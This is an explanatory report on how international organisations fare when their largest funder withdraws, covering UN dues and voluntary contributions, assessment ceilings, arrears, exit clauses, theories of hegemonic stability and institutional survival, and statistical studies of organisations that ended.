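# How international organisations fare after their largest funder withdraws support

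## How international organisations are paid for, left and closed

An international organisation is a body that states create by treaty to work together on tasks such as keeping the peace, tracking epidemics or settling what one country's post office owes another for delivering its mail. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations*, count a body as one if it has at least three member states, regular meetings and a secretariat, which is a permanent staff that runs it between meetings. These organisations cannot levy taxes, so they depend mostly on money from governments. In many of them a single government, the largest funder, provides a fifth or more of the income. In much of the UN system this is the United States, which is why academic writing on the subject often refers to it as the "hegemon".

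In January 2026 President Trump told US agencies to end participation in, or funding of, 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities, according to *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Organisations that lost their largest funder have carried on, shrunk or closed, and the bodies that governments have set up or proposed for artificial intelligence face the same risk. The outcome depends a good deal on what kind of money the funder was supplying and how it withdrew.

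### Dues and gifts

The UN System Chief Executives Board (2024) sorts the revenue of UN organisations into four types. Assessed contributions are dues that members owe by treaty, in proportions they have agreed. Voluntary core contributions are gifts whose use the donor does not restrict. Voluntary non-core contributions, usually called earmarked, are gifts for a purpose the donor names, such as a vaccination drive in one country. The fourth type is revenue from other activities, such as fees for services.

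Hirschmann (2021) points out in *The Reassertion of National Sovereignty* that a state can lawfully cut a voluntary contribution but breaks an obligation if it refuses to pay its dues.

Most of the UN system's income comes from voluntary contributions, not dues. According to Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, voluntary contributions came to $46.8 billion in 2024, or 68.4% of the total. Donors had earmarked $41.4 billion of that, about three-fifths of the system's whole income, for specific purposes.

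Earmarked funding also fluctuates the most. According to the Secretary-General's report on funding (United Nations, 2025), contributions to the UN development system fell by 16%, or nearly $9 billion, in 2023, and earmarked money accounted for 95% of the fall. The size of the fall depends on the accounting. OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system*, which counts disbursements at constant prices, shows a drop of only 2.8% in 2023, followed by a larger one of 9.8% in 2024. Core funding also fell in 2024, so it is steadier than earmarked funding but not secure.

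### Who owes what

Members divide the dues using a formula called a scale of assessments. The UN's General Assembly, where every member has one vote, revises its scale every three years with the help of an 18-member Committee on Contributions. The Assembly aims to charge members "broadly according to capacity to pay", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

The page of the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* explains how members' shares of the budget are calculated for 2025–2027. The calculation starts from each country's gross national income, averaged over three years and over six, and converted in most cases at market exchange rates. The committee then makes an allowance for debt and another, at a rate of 80%, for low income per head. If a country's income per head is half the average for all members, it is 50% below the threshold, so the second allowance removes 40%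 of its income (80% of 50%) and only 60% counts. Other members pay the difference. No member pays less than 0.001% of the budget or more than 22%, and none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01%.

That last limit exists for the United States. In 1946 capacity to pay would have put the US share just under 50%. The United States argued that no member should ever pay more than 25%, but offered to pay a third for the time being because the war had ruined so many other members. The Assembly settled on 39.89%, and the other members' shares went up to cover the difference. This account comes from Yugoslavia's delegate, speaking in a budget debate recorded in the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, 1531st Meeting* (1972). He was arguing against a further cut and had no reason to favour the American position, but his figures are specific. The ceiling came down to a third and then, in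 1957, to 30%. The US share had still not fallen to 30% in 1972, when the United States asked for 25%.

The United States got the 25% ceiling it wanted. A paper of the UN Committee on Contributions lists that figure as the maximum "in principle", and the US rate stayed there until the end of 2000. On 23 December 2000 the Assembly lowered the ceiling again, and with it the US rate, to 22% from January 2001. Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Regular Budget Contributions* (2010) ties that step to conditions that Congress had set for releasing money to pay old US debts to the UN.

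The official reason for a ceiling is instead to keep the organisation from depending too heavily on a single member, as the human rights group ISHR explains. Both accounts can be true, because a ceiling gives the richest member a discount and also limits the damage if that member leaves.

Lowering the ceiling on dues reduced the UN's dependence on American dues but not on American voluntary contributions. In the 1972 debate, Ghana's delegate recalled that the Lodge Commission, which had recommended the 25% ceiling, wanted each cut in the US share of the dues matched by at least as large a rise in US voluntary contributions. Whether or not anyone followed that plan, most American money now comes as voluntary contributions. The United States gave the UN system more than $14 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Funding the United Nations*. Its dues for the UN's regular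 budget, which pays for the headquarters and the standing work, are 22% of $3.45 billion in 2026, or about $760 million.

On the current scale, China pays 20.004%, above a fifth for the first time, and Japan pays 6.930% (The Japan Times, 2024). Many of the UN's specialised agencies, which are legally separate organisations with their own budgets, follow the same scale. Peacekeeping uses a modified scale on which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay extra. For 2025, the United States' share is 26.16% and China's is 23.79%, according to United Nations tables.

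### Owing money and keeping the vote

The Secretary-General sends out the bills for the regular budget each January, and members have 30 days to pay, but few pay on time. Dues still unpaid after the deadline are called arrears. Withholding means staying a member but deliberately holding back dues, and it can hurt the organisation's cash flow more than leaving would.

For most of the year, a member that pays late leaves the UN as short of cash as one that refuses to pay. China finished paying its 2024 dues on 27 December and its 2025 dues on 29 October, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). The United States paid nothing towards the regular budget in 2025, as Yeo (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The UN therefore went without nearly half of its regular budget for ten months. China's payment then cleared its debt, while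 the American debt carried over into the next year. The UN reported record arrears of $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and Yeo put the US share of regular-budget arrears at 95%.

An accounting rule made this worse until mid-2026. When the UN ended a year without spending its whole budget, it had to credit the unspent part against members' next dues, even if it had never received that money. One member's failure to pay therefore cut every member's bill the next year, and the cash shortage grew. These credits came to 9.3% of the 2025 regular budget, according to PassBlue's *The UN Chief's Plan to Ease the Organization's Cash Crunch* (2026), which cited confidential UN documents. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, and the UN now returns only money that it received and did not use, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial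 Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026).

The UN's main means of pressing a member to pay is Article 19 of its Charter. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed the dues it owed for the preceding two full years, though the Assembly may let it keep voting if the failure to pay was beyond its control. The rule does affect small and troubled states. Ten members had reached this threshold in January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 January 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025), and Venezuela had lost its vote by January 2026.

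The rule that takes away a member's vote over unpaid dues is weak against a large payer. A government can skip nearly two years of dues, then pay roughly one year's worth every year, and keep its vote indefinitely without ever clearing the debt. The United States has come close to doing this. *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN*, by casquebleu, puts the US debt at the end of September 2025 at more than one year's dues and somewhat less than two. In September 2026 the US paid $725 million for the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, and a UN spokesperson confirmed that its vote was safe for 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed in UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*. At the end of that month it still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service.

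The threat of losing its vote under Article 19 may have prompted the United States to pay part of its debt, but it did not get the full debt paid. The timing, a week before the General Assembly met, suggests a link, although a US official had tied any payment to UN reform. Losing the vote would not have hurt the United States much, because the penalty applies only in the General Assembly and the country would have kept its seat, vote and veto in the Security Council. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome* called the effect more symbolic than practical.

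### Leaving

A member that wants to leave an organisation entirely looks for an exit clause, a provision in the founding treaty that lets a state depart lawfully. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, uses a small model to explain why such clauses appear in treaties meant to bind members together. In the model, a core of members can win votes and a weak bloc cannot, but both gain something by joining. Later the core may push through a policy that benefits it by some amount *x* and harms the weak bloc by the same amount. If the weak bloc can leave freely, it will do so once *x* is larger than its original gain. The core knows this and keeps *x* below that point, so the clause protects the weak bloc even if nobody ever uses it.

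The evidence fits. Among organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where every member has a veto. (That is a correlation, and founders may have had other reasons.)

"Weak" here means easily outvoted, not necessarily poor. In an assembly with one vote per member, a government that pays 22% of the dues but disagrees with most other members is in the weak bloc, so the insurance protects it too. Daßler and colleagues note that in many organisations wealthy countries pay most of the budget while less wealthy ones decide how to spend it, and that the main donors have a history of either demanding a veto or leaving.

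In most international organisations, a state that gives notice of withdrawal remains a member for another six months to a year, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. The wait can be longer. The United States announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in July 2025, and the exit takes effect on 31 December 2026. Lists of withdrawals can therefore give dates more than a year apart for the same departure, depending on whether the compiler uses the date of the notice or of the exit.

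A state can also use the notice period to bargain, since it can take its notice back. In 2018 the Trump administration moved to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States, and called off the exit before the notice period ended. Notice also gives the remaining members time to redraw the budget, whereas they get no such warning when a state withholds its contributions.

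### What the others would have to pay

Suppose a departing member paid a share *s* of the dues, and the remaining members want to keep the budget unchanged. Together they paid 1 − *s* of the dues and must now pay all of them, so each member's bill is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*), an increase of *s*/(1 − *s*).

| Share of dues the departing member paid | Increase in every other member's bill |
|---|---|
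| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 22% | 28% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

The increase in the remaining members' bills grows faster than the departing member's share. Their bills rise by about 11% if they lose a member that pays 10% of the budget, but double if they lose one that pays 50%. The long American campaign for a lower ceiling had the side effect of moving the UN up this table, from near the bottom row to the third.

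In practice 28% is too low for a body that uses the UN scale, because the ceiling gets in the way. If the United States left such a body, China's share would rise from 20% to almost 26%, which the 22% limit forbids. China would stop at 22%, and the rest would have to find 78% of the budget where they used to pay 58%, an increase of 34%. Something like this happens already in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that the United States never joined. Its secretariat recalculates the UN scale for its own membership under the same ceiling, and Afghanistan's rate goes from 0.005% to 0.007%, as the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) notified its members. An increase of 28% would have rounded to 0.006%. (One tiny rate with three decimals is thin evidence, but it is on the right side.)

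The calculation applies to a member that leaves. If the member stays but withholds payment, its assessed share remains 22%, the other members owe the same amount as before, and the organisation is owed money it has not received.

No treaty fixes the total of voluntary contributions, no scale divides them among donors, and no donor has to replace one that leaves. Much of what the other donors give is earmarked for other purposes, so the organisation cannot simply use it to fill the gap. A hypothetical organisation might receive $20 million in dues and $80 million in voluntary contributions, with its largest funder paying 22% of the dues and 40% of the voluntary contributions. If that funder left, the organisation would lose $4.4 million in dues and $32 million in voluntary contributions. The other members could cover the lost dues by paying 28% more. To replace the voluntary contributions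 through dues as well, they would have to pay 233% more.

### Death, decay and zombies

Few governments would agree to that, so the organisation gets smaller, and eventually it may be unclear whether it still counts as alive. By the usual tests, which mirror the definition of an organisation, it is dead when it has fewer than three members, when its secretariat has dissolved, or when it has gone ten years without a plenary, a meeting open to all members. A body that held its last plenary in 2026 and kept two people in an office would not count as dead until 2036, so we cannot yet learn much about the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 by counting deaths.

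An organisation in decay survives with less money, less activity or less compliance from its remaining members. A zombie organisation still meets but makes little progress on the job its founders gave it. A list of closed organisations would miss both conditions. Hirschmann contrasts the UN Industrial Development Organization, which lost influence after budget cuts and withdrawals in the 1990s, with the UN Population Fund, which went through several rounds of cuts but expanded its influence. Both survived, so the list would not show this difference either.

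A hypothetical Lake Fisheries Bureau has 30 members and a staff of 80. It receives $8 million a year in dues and $12 million in earmarked gifts, which pay for boats that survey the fish stocks. Its largest funder, which provides $2 million of the dues and $9 million of the gifts, leaves. The other 29 members increase their dues by 33% to cover the shortfall in dues, but nobody replaces the lost gifts. Ten years later, the bureau meets every spring and employs 30 people, but its last survey was six years ago and half the members ignore the catch limits.

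A researcher counting deaths would record the bureau as a survivor, and one who looked only at dues would report a complete recovery. One who looked at total income would report decay, because it fell from $20 million to $11 million. One who looked at the bureau's work would call it a zombie, because it no longer surveys the fish in the lake. Suppose the members then close the bureau in the eleventh year and transfer its staff and boats to a larger fisheries body, which restarts the surveys. The researcher counting deaths would have to record a death in the year the work resumed.

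## Theories of whether cooperation outlasts its main backer

Scholars began to argue in the 1970s about whether cooperation outlasts its main backer. The United States seemed to be losing its economic lead, and many of them expected the trade and monetary arrangements it had sponsored to decline too. Most of the theories researchers now apply to withdrawals come from that argument. They fit imperfectly, because a country in decline may want to keep paying but be unable to, whereas a country that withdraws can usually afford to stay.

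### One dominant state

Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, traces the pessimistic case to the economist Charles Kindleberger's 1973 history of the Great Depression. The case assumes that a stable world economy is a public good, which means that countries benefit from it whether or not they contribute, and that one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Each country would therefore prefer that others provide it. As Webb and Krasner (1989) explain in *Hegemonic stability theory*, small and medium-sized countries all face this temptation, so a world made up only of such countries will have too little stability. Only a dominant state has both the power and the motive to provide it alone. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

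Kindleberger argued that the world economy needed a stabiliser, a country that would keep its market open to imports, lend long-term when other economies were shrinking and provide emergency money in a crisis. He thought the Depression was so deep because Britain could no longer do these things and the United States would not. Keohane, a political scientist who disagreed with the theory, later named it hegemonic stability theory.

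Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a public-spirited leader. He assumed that states want income, growth, social stability and political power. Open trade raises income but disrupts society by forcing workers to move between industries. A large, advanced country suffers least from this, since trade is a small part of its economy and its workers change jobs more easily. It would also lose least if trade stopped, so it can threaten to stop trading to get its way. Such a country therefore prefers open trade. Small countries go along because they gain so much, and the dominant state can entice or push the medium-sized ones. Trade should open up while a dominant state is rising and falter as it declines.

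Krasner tested this theory on six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, and it explained three of them. The other three are more useful for thinking about withdrawal. Between the wars, the United States had the largest economy but raised its tariffs, which makes it the closest case in his data to a funder that could pay but would not. World trade did become more closed in those years, as Kindleberger's version of the theory would predict. After 1960, the American lead shrank, but trade continued to open.

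Krasner attributed the mismatch to lock-in. An open policy enriches banks and exporters, who defend it long after it has stopped suiting the state, until a war or a depression forces a change. This makes the theory more realistic but much harder to refute. If cooperation can last for decades without its original support, an organisation that is doing well five years after losing its largest funder is only weak evidence against the theory.

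The debate also had a flawed premise, because the United States was still dominant after theorists had spent some two decades discussing its departure. Its share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to under a quarter by the mid-1970s, but Cohen writes that most of the downward trends had levelled off by the end of the 1980s. Actual withdrawals are a better test of the theories, although they involve single organisations and not a whole economic order.

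### Cheaper to keep than to build

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that cooperation could continue without a dominant state. He starts from the premise that governments have common interests, which remain after the dominant state is gone. Governments often fail to act on these interests because deals take long negotiations, and none can be sure what the others are doing or whether they will cheat.

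Standing rules and a regular forum make it easier for governments to cooperate. Under the world's trade rules, for instance, a government that raises a tariff can expect retaliation, which discourages cheating. A forum that handles many issues also lets a government give way on one in return for something on another. The argument that an institution creates demand for its own continuation by supplying good information goes back to *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982).

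Keohane's argument that an institution is easier to maintain than to create matters most for withdrawals. Suppose an organisation cost $100 million to negotiate and set up, costs $10 million a year to run, and is still worth $15 million a year to the remaining members after its main backer leaves. Over ten years, they gain $50 million by keeping it. If it did not exist, they would not spend $100 million to create it for the same gain. Keohane thought states could create institutions without a dominant state, but not easily.

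*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) mentions a related argument from sunk costs, in which governments see the years they spent negotiating as a reason to carry on. One objection is that they can't recover what they spent, whether or not they carry on. This objection doesn't apply to Keohane's argument, which depends on the cost of starting again.

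The argument that cooperation can outlast its main backer is weaker for organisations that do expensive work. Rules and information are fairly cheap to supply, but vaccines and food for refugees are not. If the largest funder's donations paid for most of that work, the organisation might, for example, be worth $6 million a year to the remaining funders but cost $10 million to run. They would then lose money by keeping it, however much it had cost to set up.

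### A small enough group

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, challenged two assumptions that the theory needs. The first is that the problems states share are public goods. Many are not. For example, a laboratory can turn away scientists whose governments don't pay. The second is that states cannot act collectively without a dominant state, which Snidal thought was probably false. He relied on the idea of a "k-group", a group of states small enough for each to make its contribution conditional on the others'. Cohen credits this idea to the game theorist Thomas Schelling.

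In a hypothetical example, a tsunami-warning network costs $100 million a year and gives no useful warnings on a smaller budget. Its largest member gets $120 million a year in benefits, so it pays the whole cost and still gains $20 million. Three mid-sized members get benefits of $50 million, $40 million and $35 million, and five small islands get $1 million each, but none of these eight members pays anything.

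Then the largest member leaves. The three mid-sized members together get $125 million of benefit from a network that costs $100 million. If they split the bill in proportion to their benefits, they pay $40 million, $32 million and $28 million, and each still gains ($10 million, $8 million and $7 million). None of them can do better by refusing to pay. If one refused, the other two and the islands would get at most $95 million of benefit, so they would not pay the $100 million and the network would close. The islands still pay nothing, but this does no harm.

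Now suppose that many of the best sensors are on the departing member's coast and it switches them off. Warnings then arrive later, and the benefits to the three remaining members fall to $35 million, $28 million and $22 million. The total is $85 million, or $90 million with the islands included. No division of the $100 million bill would leave everyone better off, so the network closes unless the members can design a cheaper one.

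Members may still fail to fund the network even when their combined benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose the three mid-sized members and the islands were replaced by 125 small members that each get $1 million of benefit. The total would again be $125 million, and if everyone paid $0.8 million, everyone would gain. But if any one member stopped paying, the other 124 would still find the network worth having. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay, which was Kindleberger's original worry. The group argument works best when a few members get most of the benefit.

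Snidal also made the stronger claim that a dominant power's decline may leave states better off as a group, with the benefits better distributed. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accepted that cooperation can survive such a decline but considered Snidal's argument for this ill-founded, and offered a different model. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that the critics of hegemonic stability theory had overstated their case. Withdrawal is a harder test of cooperation than decline, because a declining state can still pay part of the cost.

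The same reasoning leads von Borzyskowski and Vabulas to doubt that an organisation is in more danger when several members leave. A smaller group cooperates more easily, and the members who leave are often those who disagreed with the rest. In the tsunami example, this argument would hold if the islands left, but not if any of the three paying members did.

### Staff with jobs to keep

The theories so far treat international organisations as something governments use. Strange (1998), in *Why do International Organisations Never Die?*, thought some of her colleagues were too kind to their staff. She saw many secretariats as self-perpetuating bureaucracies that live in symbiosis with member governments and can therefore survive a good deal of local trouble.

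Principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study delegation, helps explain why a secretariat might try to keep an organisation open after its largest funder withdraws. A principal gives a task to an agent but cannot watch everything the agent does. Here the member states are the principals and the secretariat is the agent. Governments delegate because the staff have time and expertise. After some years the staff know more than most governments do about the budget, the programmes and which ministers might help. They have a motive to keep the organisation open because they would lose their jobs if it closed. They also have some means of doing so, such as offering reforms to an unhappy member or looking for new donors. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) points out in *After Exit* that a secretariat that can collect voluntary contributions may campaign to replace the lost funding itself.

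The "never" in Strange's title is an exaggeration. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) reports in *Death of international organizations* that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations states have created since 1815 have died. Nearly all staff want to keep their jobs, so that motive cannot explain which organisations die. The difference must come from the staff's means to defend their organisation, and Debre and Dijkstra (2020) therefore tested in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* whether the size of the secretariat matters. Losing the largest funder directly reduces those means, because an organisation short of money may have to dismiss the staff who would have defended it.

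Staff can also keep an organisation open without keeping it useful. The zombie organisations described earlier are what one would expect if staff cared about their organisation's survival and members no longer cared much about its results.

### Someone willing and able to lead

Tim Heinkelmann-Wild, a political scientist at LMU Munich, developed a theory specifically about withdrawal. In his 2021 paper, he distinguishes two kinds of damage. The departing state takes away money and political power, and it casts doubt on whether the organisation deserves support. Each loss can make the other worse. An organisation with less money performs worse and seems less worth defending, and governments that disliked its rules have an excuse to break them.

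Other powerful states can repair both kinds of damage. They can replace some of the money and use trade deals or sanctions to keep other members cooperating, which Heinkelmann-Wild calls hard power. They can also use soft power, by defending the organisation in public and persuading waverers to stay. They have selfish reasons to do so, since large economies gain a lot from cooperation, a rescue brings prestige, and they can shape the rules once the departing state is gone. Heinkelmann-Wild therefore expects an organisation to be more resilient the more powerful states it still has as members, and less resilient if the departing state remains essential to solving the problem, as a large carbon emitter is to climate policy. The tsunami network without its best sensors is in this position. A departing state may also press others to leave, which makes a rescue harder.

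The paper allowed that an organisation with precise rules, a capable staff and a good reputation of its own might survive even without a new leader. In Heinkelmann-Wild's later book manuscript, also called *After Exit*, the argument has become "leadership transition theory", in which survival depends on whether others are "willing and able" to lead. Secretariats now count among the possible leaders, so the theory includes much of the argument about staff.

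Heinkelmann-Wild's theory differs from Kindleberger's over how many states have to pay. He told Louis, in an interview in *Multilateralism without the United States*, that no single actor can make up for the loss of the United States. A new leader, however rich, must therefore persuade others to contribute. He gave the example of China, which let the European Union lead the response to the American blockade of the World Trade Organization's appeals body because it judged the Europeans more persuasive.

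The theory also accounts for the work of organising a group, which the group argument leaves out. All three members of the tsunami network gain if they all pay, but each has to believe that the other two will. Somebody has to call a meeting, propose the split and probably pay first. Suppose this would cost the member with the largest benefit $12 million in diplomatic effort. Its gain from the network is only $10 million, so it will not lead unless it values the extra influence or prestige at more than $2 million. If nobody else leads either, the network closes even though the three members' benefits exceed its cost.

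The theory's weak point is the word "willing". Once the outcome is known, a researcher can easily conclude that someone was willing to lead an organisation that survived, or that nobody was willing to lead one that failed. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers have to measure willingness before the outcome is known, for example from early pledges or public commitments. The 2021 paper proposes counting the powerful states that remain, which avoids the circularity but measures only the ability to lead.

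### Where the predictions differ

Every theory here except hegemonic stability theory suggests that many organisations will survive. Counting survivors therefore provides evidence mainly against that theory and does little to distinguish between the others. Telling the others apart requires knowing who paid afterwards, who organised the payment and whether the work continued.

| Theory | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
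|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic stability theory | Cooperation weakens, perhaps only at the next crisis, and recovers only under one dominant state | Several mid-sized payers keep the work going through a crisis |
| Keohane's argument | Members keep an organisation that they would not now found, above all if it mainly supplies rules and information | A cheap and useful organisation closes, or members readily found a new one without the backer |
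| Snidal's group argument | Survival depends on whether a few remaining members gain more than the full cost | A few members gain more than the cost and the organisation still closes |
| Secretariat self-interest | Organisations with strong secretariats survive even when members gain little, often as zombies | Members quickly close organisations with large, capable staffs |
| Leadership transition theory | Of two organisations with similar members, costs and staff, the one that finds a persuasive leader does better | Organisations recover with no visible leader, or fail despite a willing and able one |

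## Statistical studies of withdrawals and of organisations that ended

Many international organisations end without any member withdrawing, so judging the effect of a withdrawal requires knowing how often organisations end anyway. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended. These had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 had lasted a decade or less.

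The work of the organisations counted as ended often moved elsewhere. Members replaced 61 of the 218 organisations with a successor and merged another 40 into other bodies. They formally dissolved 58 and stopped using another 48. Only four ended because their treaties expired.

### Which organisations end

War is the most visible cause of organisations ending. About 25% of existing organisations ended in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s, compared with 5% in the 1980s. Of the 47 that existed on the eve of the First World War, 16 ended during the war or in the ten years after it. These included both security organisations and six of the ten economic ones, but only two of the 19 technical ones. The survivors included the bodies that ran international post and telegraphy.

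Technical organisations also did better over the two centuries. Their yearly risk of ending without a successor was about half that of economic organisations, while security organisations had nearly twice the risk. This is plausibly because technical bodies do useful work that governments seldom quarrel about. The evidence on breadth is mixed, since general-purpose organisations seem to have lasted longer than economic ones, but when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni measured the range of issues separately, the broadest organisations did no better than the rest.

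Organisations with more members also lasted longer. Each additional member was associated with a risk of ending about 3% lower, so 20 more members were associated with roughly half the risk. This fits poorly with the economist Mancur Olson's argument, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), that small groups cooperate more easily. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that a large membership brings more money and staff, and that a varied one means some members still need the organisation after a shock in one region. However, she counted members when each organisation ended (or in 2015, if it still existed), so some organisations may have had few members because they were already failing. Debre and Dijkstra, who counted members year by year, found no clear effect of membership size on whether organisations ended.

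Young organisations are the most likely to end. The risk falls over the first 30 years and levels off at around 50 years, perhaps because governments have by then built their own routines around the organisation or because the weak organisations have already ended.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left budgets out of her analysis because comparing a budget from 1860 with a modern one would mean little. One of her cases, the European Commission of the Danube, kept the lower river open to shipping, collected dues from passing ships and could borrow from private lenders. It survived the First World War, during which nine of Europe's 12 regional organisations ended, and lasted until 1939. Its own income may have helped, but the commission also had its own police and courts and did work that nobody else could easily take over.

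### Large secretariats and zombies

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether secretariat size affected survival in a sample of 150 organisations, 36 of which ended between 1815 and 2014 without being replaced or absorbed. Organisations with more than 50 staff had between a tenth and a quarter of the yearly risk of ending this way that smaller ones had, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. Only four large organisations in the sample ended this way: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council COMECON, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, a computing body.

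Strange would have expected organisations with large staffs to survive more often, but the size of this effect is uncertain. Exact staff numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of those without them had failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation as small when the sources gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so they may have misclassified some large ones that died. They also added a few prominent organisations to their random sample, including the UN and the International Monetary Fund, and all of these had survived. Both choices may exaggerate how much a large staff protects an organisation.

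The direction of causation is also uncertain. Governments give large staffs to organisations they value and would probably keep anyway. Debre and Dijkstra say they do not try to settle this. Because hardly any organisation in their sample went from large to small, the result compares bodies that were always large with bodies that were always small. An organisation that dismisses half its staff after losing its largest funder belongs to neither group.

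They found no clear evidence that an exit clause in the founding treaty, or the distribution of power among members, affected whether an organisation ended. The finding about power is weak evidence against hegemonic stability theory, which would predict that organisations with a dominant member last longer.

In *Life, death, or zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray sorted 67 regional economic organisations into the working, the dead and the "zombies", which still operate but make little progress towards their goals. Organisations were more likely to be working if their secretariats could attract talented staff and act with some independence. This is better evidence that staff matter than a count of deaths, because it takes account of what the organisations did, not just whether they survived.

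Gray's work also shows that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 after Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency, and resumed in 2012. Under the ten-year rule, it would have counted as dead from 2004. Such recoveries seem to be rare, though, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that most organisations inactive for ten years stay inactive.

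### Estimating the effect of an exit

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) looked at exits, which none of these studies did, using data on 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted 136 deaths, about a quarter of the organisations. This share is lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's because they did not count an organisation as dead if another replaced or absorbed it. On average, 0.7% of organisations died each year.

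They dated each exit to the year the state announced it, and asked whether the organisation was more likely to end the following year. They left out two small organisations that ended with the exit itself. One was the G3, a group of Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela, which fell below the minimum of three members when Venezuela left.

Their method, the Cox model, compares organisations of the same age. Suppose that 100 organisations are 20 years old, five of them lost a member last year, and one of the 100 now dies. If an exit multiplies the risk of death by *r*, the chance that the dead organisation is one of the five is 5*r*/(5*r* + 95). This is 5% if exits have no effect (*r* = 1) and about 21% if an exit multiplies the risk by five (*r* = 5). The model repeats this calculation for every death in the data and finds the value of *r* that makes the observed pattern of deaths most likely.

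That value is the hazard ratio, the yearly risk after an exit divided by the yearly risk without one. Published tables usually give its natural logarithm, called the coefficient, so a coefficient of zero means no effect and a negative one means a lower risk. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also allowed for each organisation's region, purpose, membership rules and number of members, and for the two world wars. Some of this information was missing, which reduced the number of organisations to 485.

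| Who announced an exit the year before | Coefficient (standard error) | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 (0.711) | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member | 0.264 (0.341) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| Each additional 10% of the members | 0.21 (0.27) | 1.2 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| A founding member | 1.664 (0.669) | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |
| An economically powerful member | −36.989 (0.288) | Almost zero | Not meaningful |

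### One member leaves, or several

The best estimate is that an organisation's risk of ending is 1.6 times as high after an exit by any member. The interval runs from 0.4 to about 6, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of more than half to a roughly sixfold increase. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas read this as support for their view that an average exit does not raise the risk. The result is compatible with that view but too imprecise to show that exits are safe.

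Their result stayed substantially the same when they left out American exits, organisations that manage commodities, or the years of the world wars. These checks make it less likely that one unusual group of cases produced the result, but the interval is still wide.

The interval is wide because few organisations die in any given year. The data contain 252 cases in which an organisation had at least one exit in a year. If exits had no effect, the average annual risk of 0.7% would lead to fewer than two deaths the following year among these cases. The hazard ratio of 1.6 is therefore probably based on about three deaths.

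The evidence on exits by several members at once is no stronger. If 10% of members leave together, the risk is an estimated 1.2 times as high, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.1. Exits on that scale are unusual. In half of the years with an exit, fewer than 4% of members left.

In an earlier draft of the paper, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas reported that exits by several members raise an organisation's risk of death. They reject this in the published version. Because the conclusion changed between drafts, it probably depends on a handful of cases and on how the researchers measured them, so neither version deserves much confidence.

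Outcomes differ from case to case. Four countries, 63% of the members, left the Central European Free Trade Agreement in 2004 because they were joining the European Union. The organisation continued, and six new members joined within a few years. The departing countries were not protesting against the agreement, and the remaining countries still wanted what it offered.

The League of Nations is the best-known case of mass exit. It had 58 members at its height and 23 when it was dissolved on 19 April 1946. A model that predicts only one year ahead is badly suited to such a slow decline because it treats each year's departures as a separate event. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also tested longer-term and cumulative effects and report mostly similar results.

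Even so, the League is weak evidence about the effect of exits alone. Debre and Dijkstra attribute its end to the Second World War, which had destroyed the peace the League existed to protect. The League's failure to stop aggression may have led to both the departures and its end. The United Nations then took over several of its functions, so Eilstrup-Sangiovanni classes it as an organisation with a successor.

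### When a founder leaves

An organisation's risk of death is about five times as high after a founding member leaves, a statistically significant difference. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest this is because founders give an organisation legitimacy and remember its purpose, so other members may reconsider their own commitment when a founder leaves.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas accept that the exit of founding members may be a symptom of an organisation's decline and not its cause, and their cases suggest this. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, began in 1961, and its members soon disagreed about its purpose and its relations with France. Mauritania left in 1965, three more founders left in 1974, and the organisation ended in 1985. The same disagreements seem to have caused both the exits and the organisation's end. Founders also left the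 Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, shortly before it dissolved, but it would not have survived the end of the Cold War even if they had stayed.

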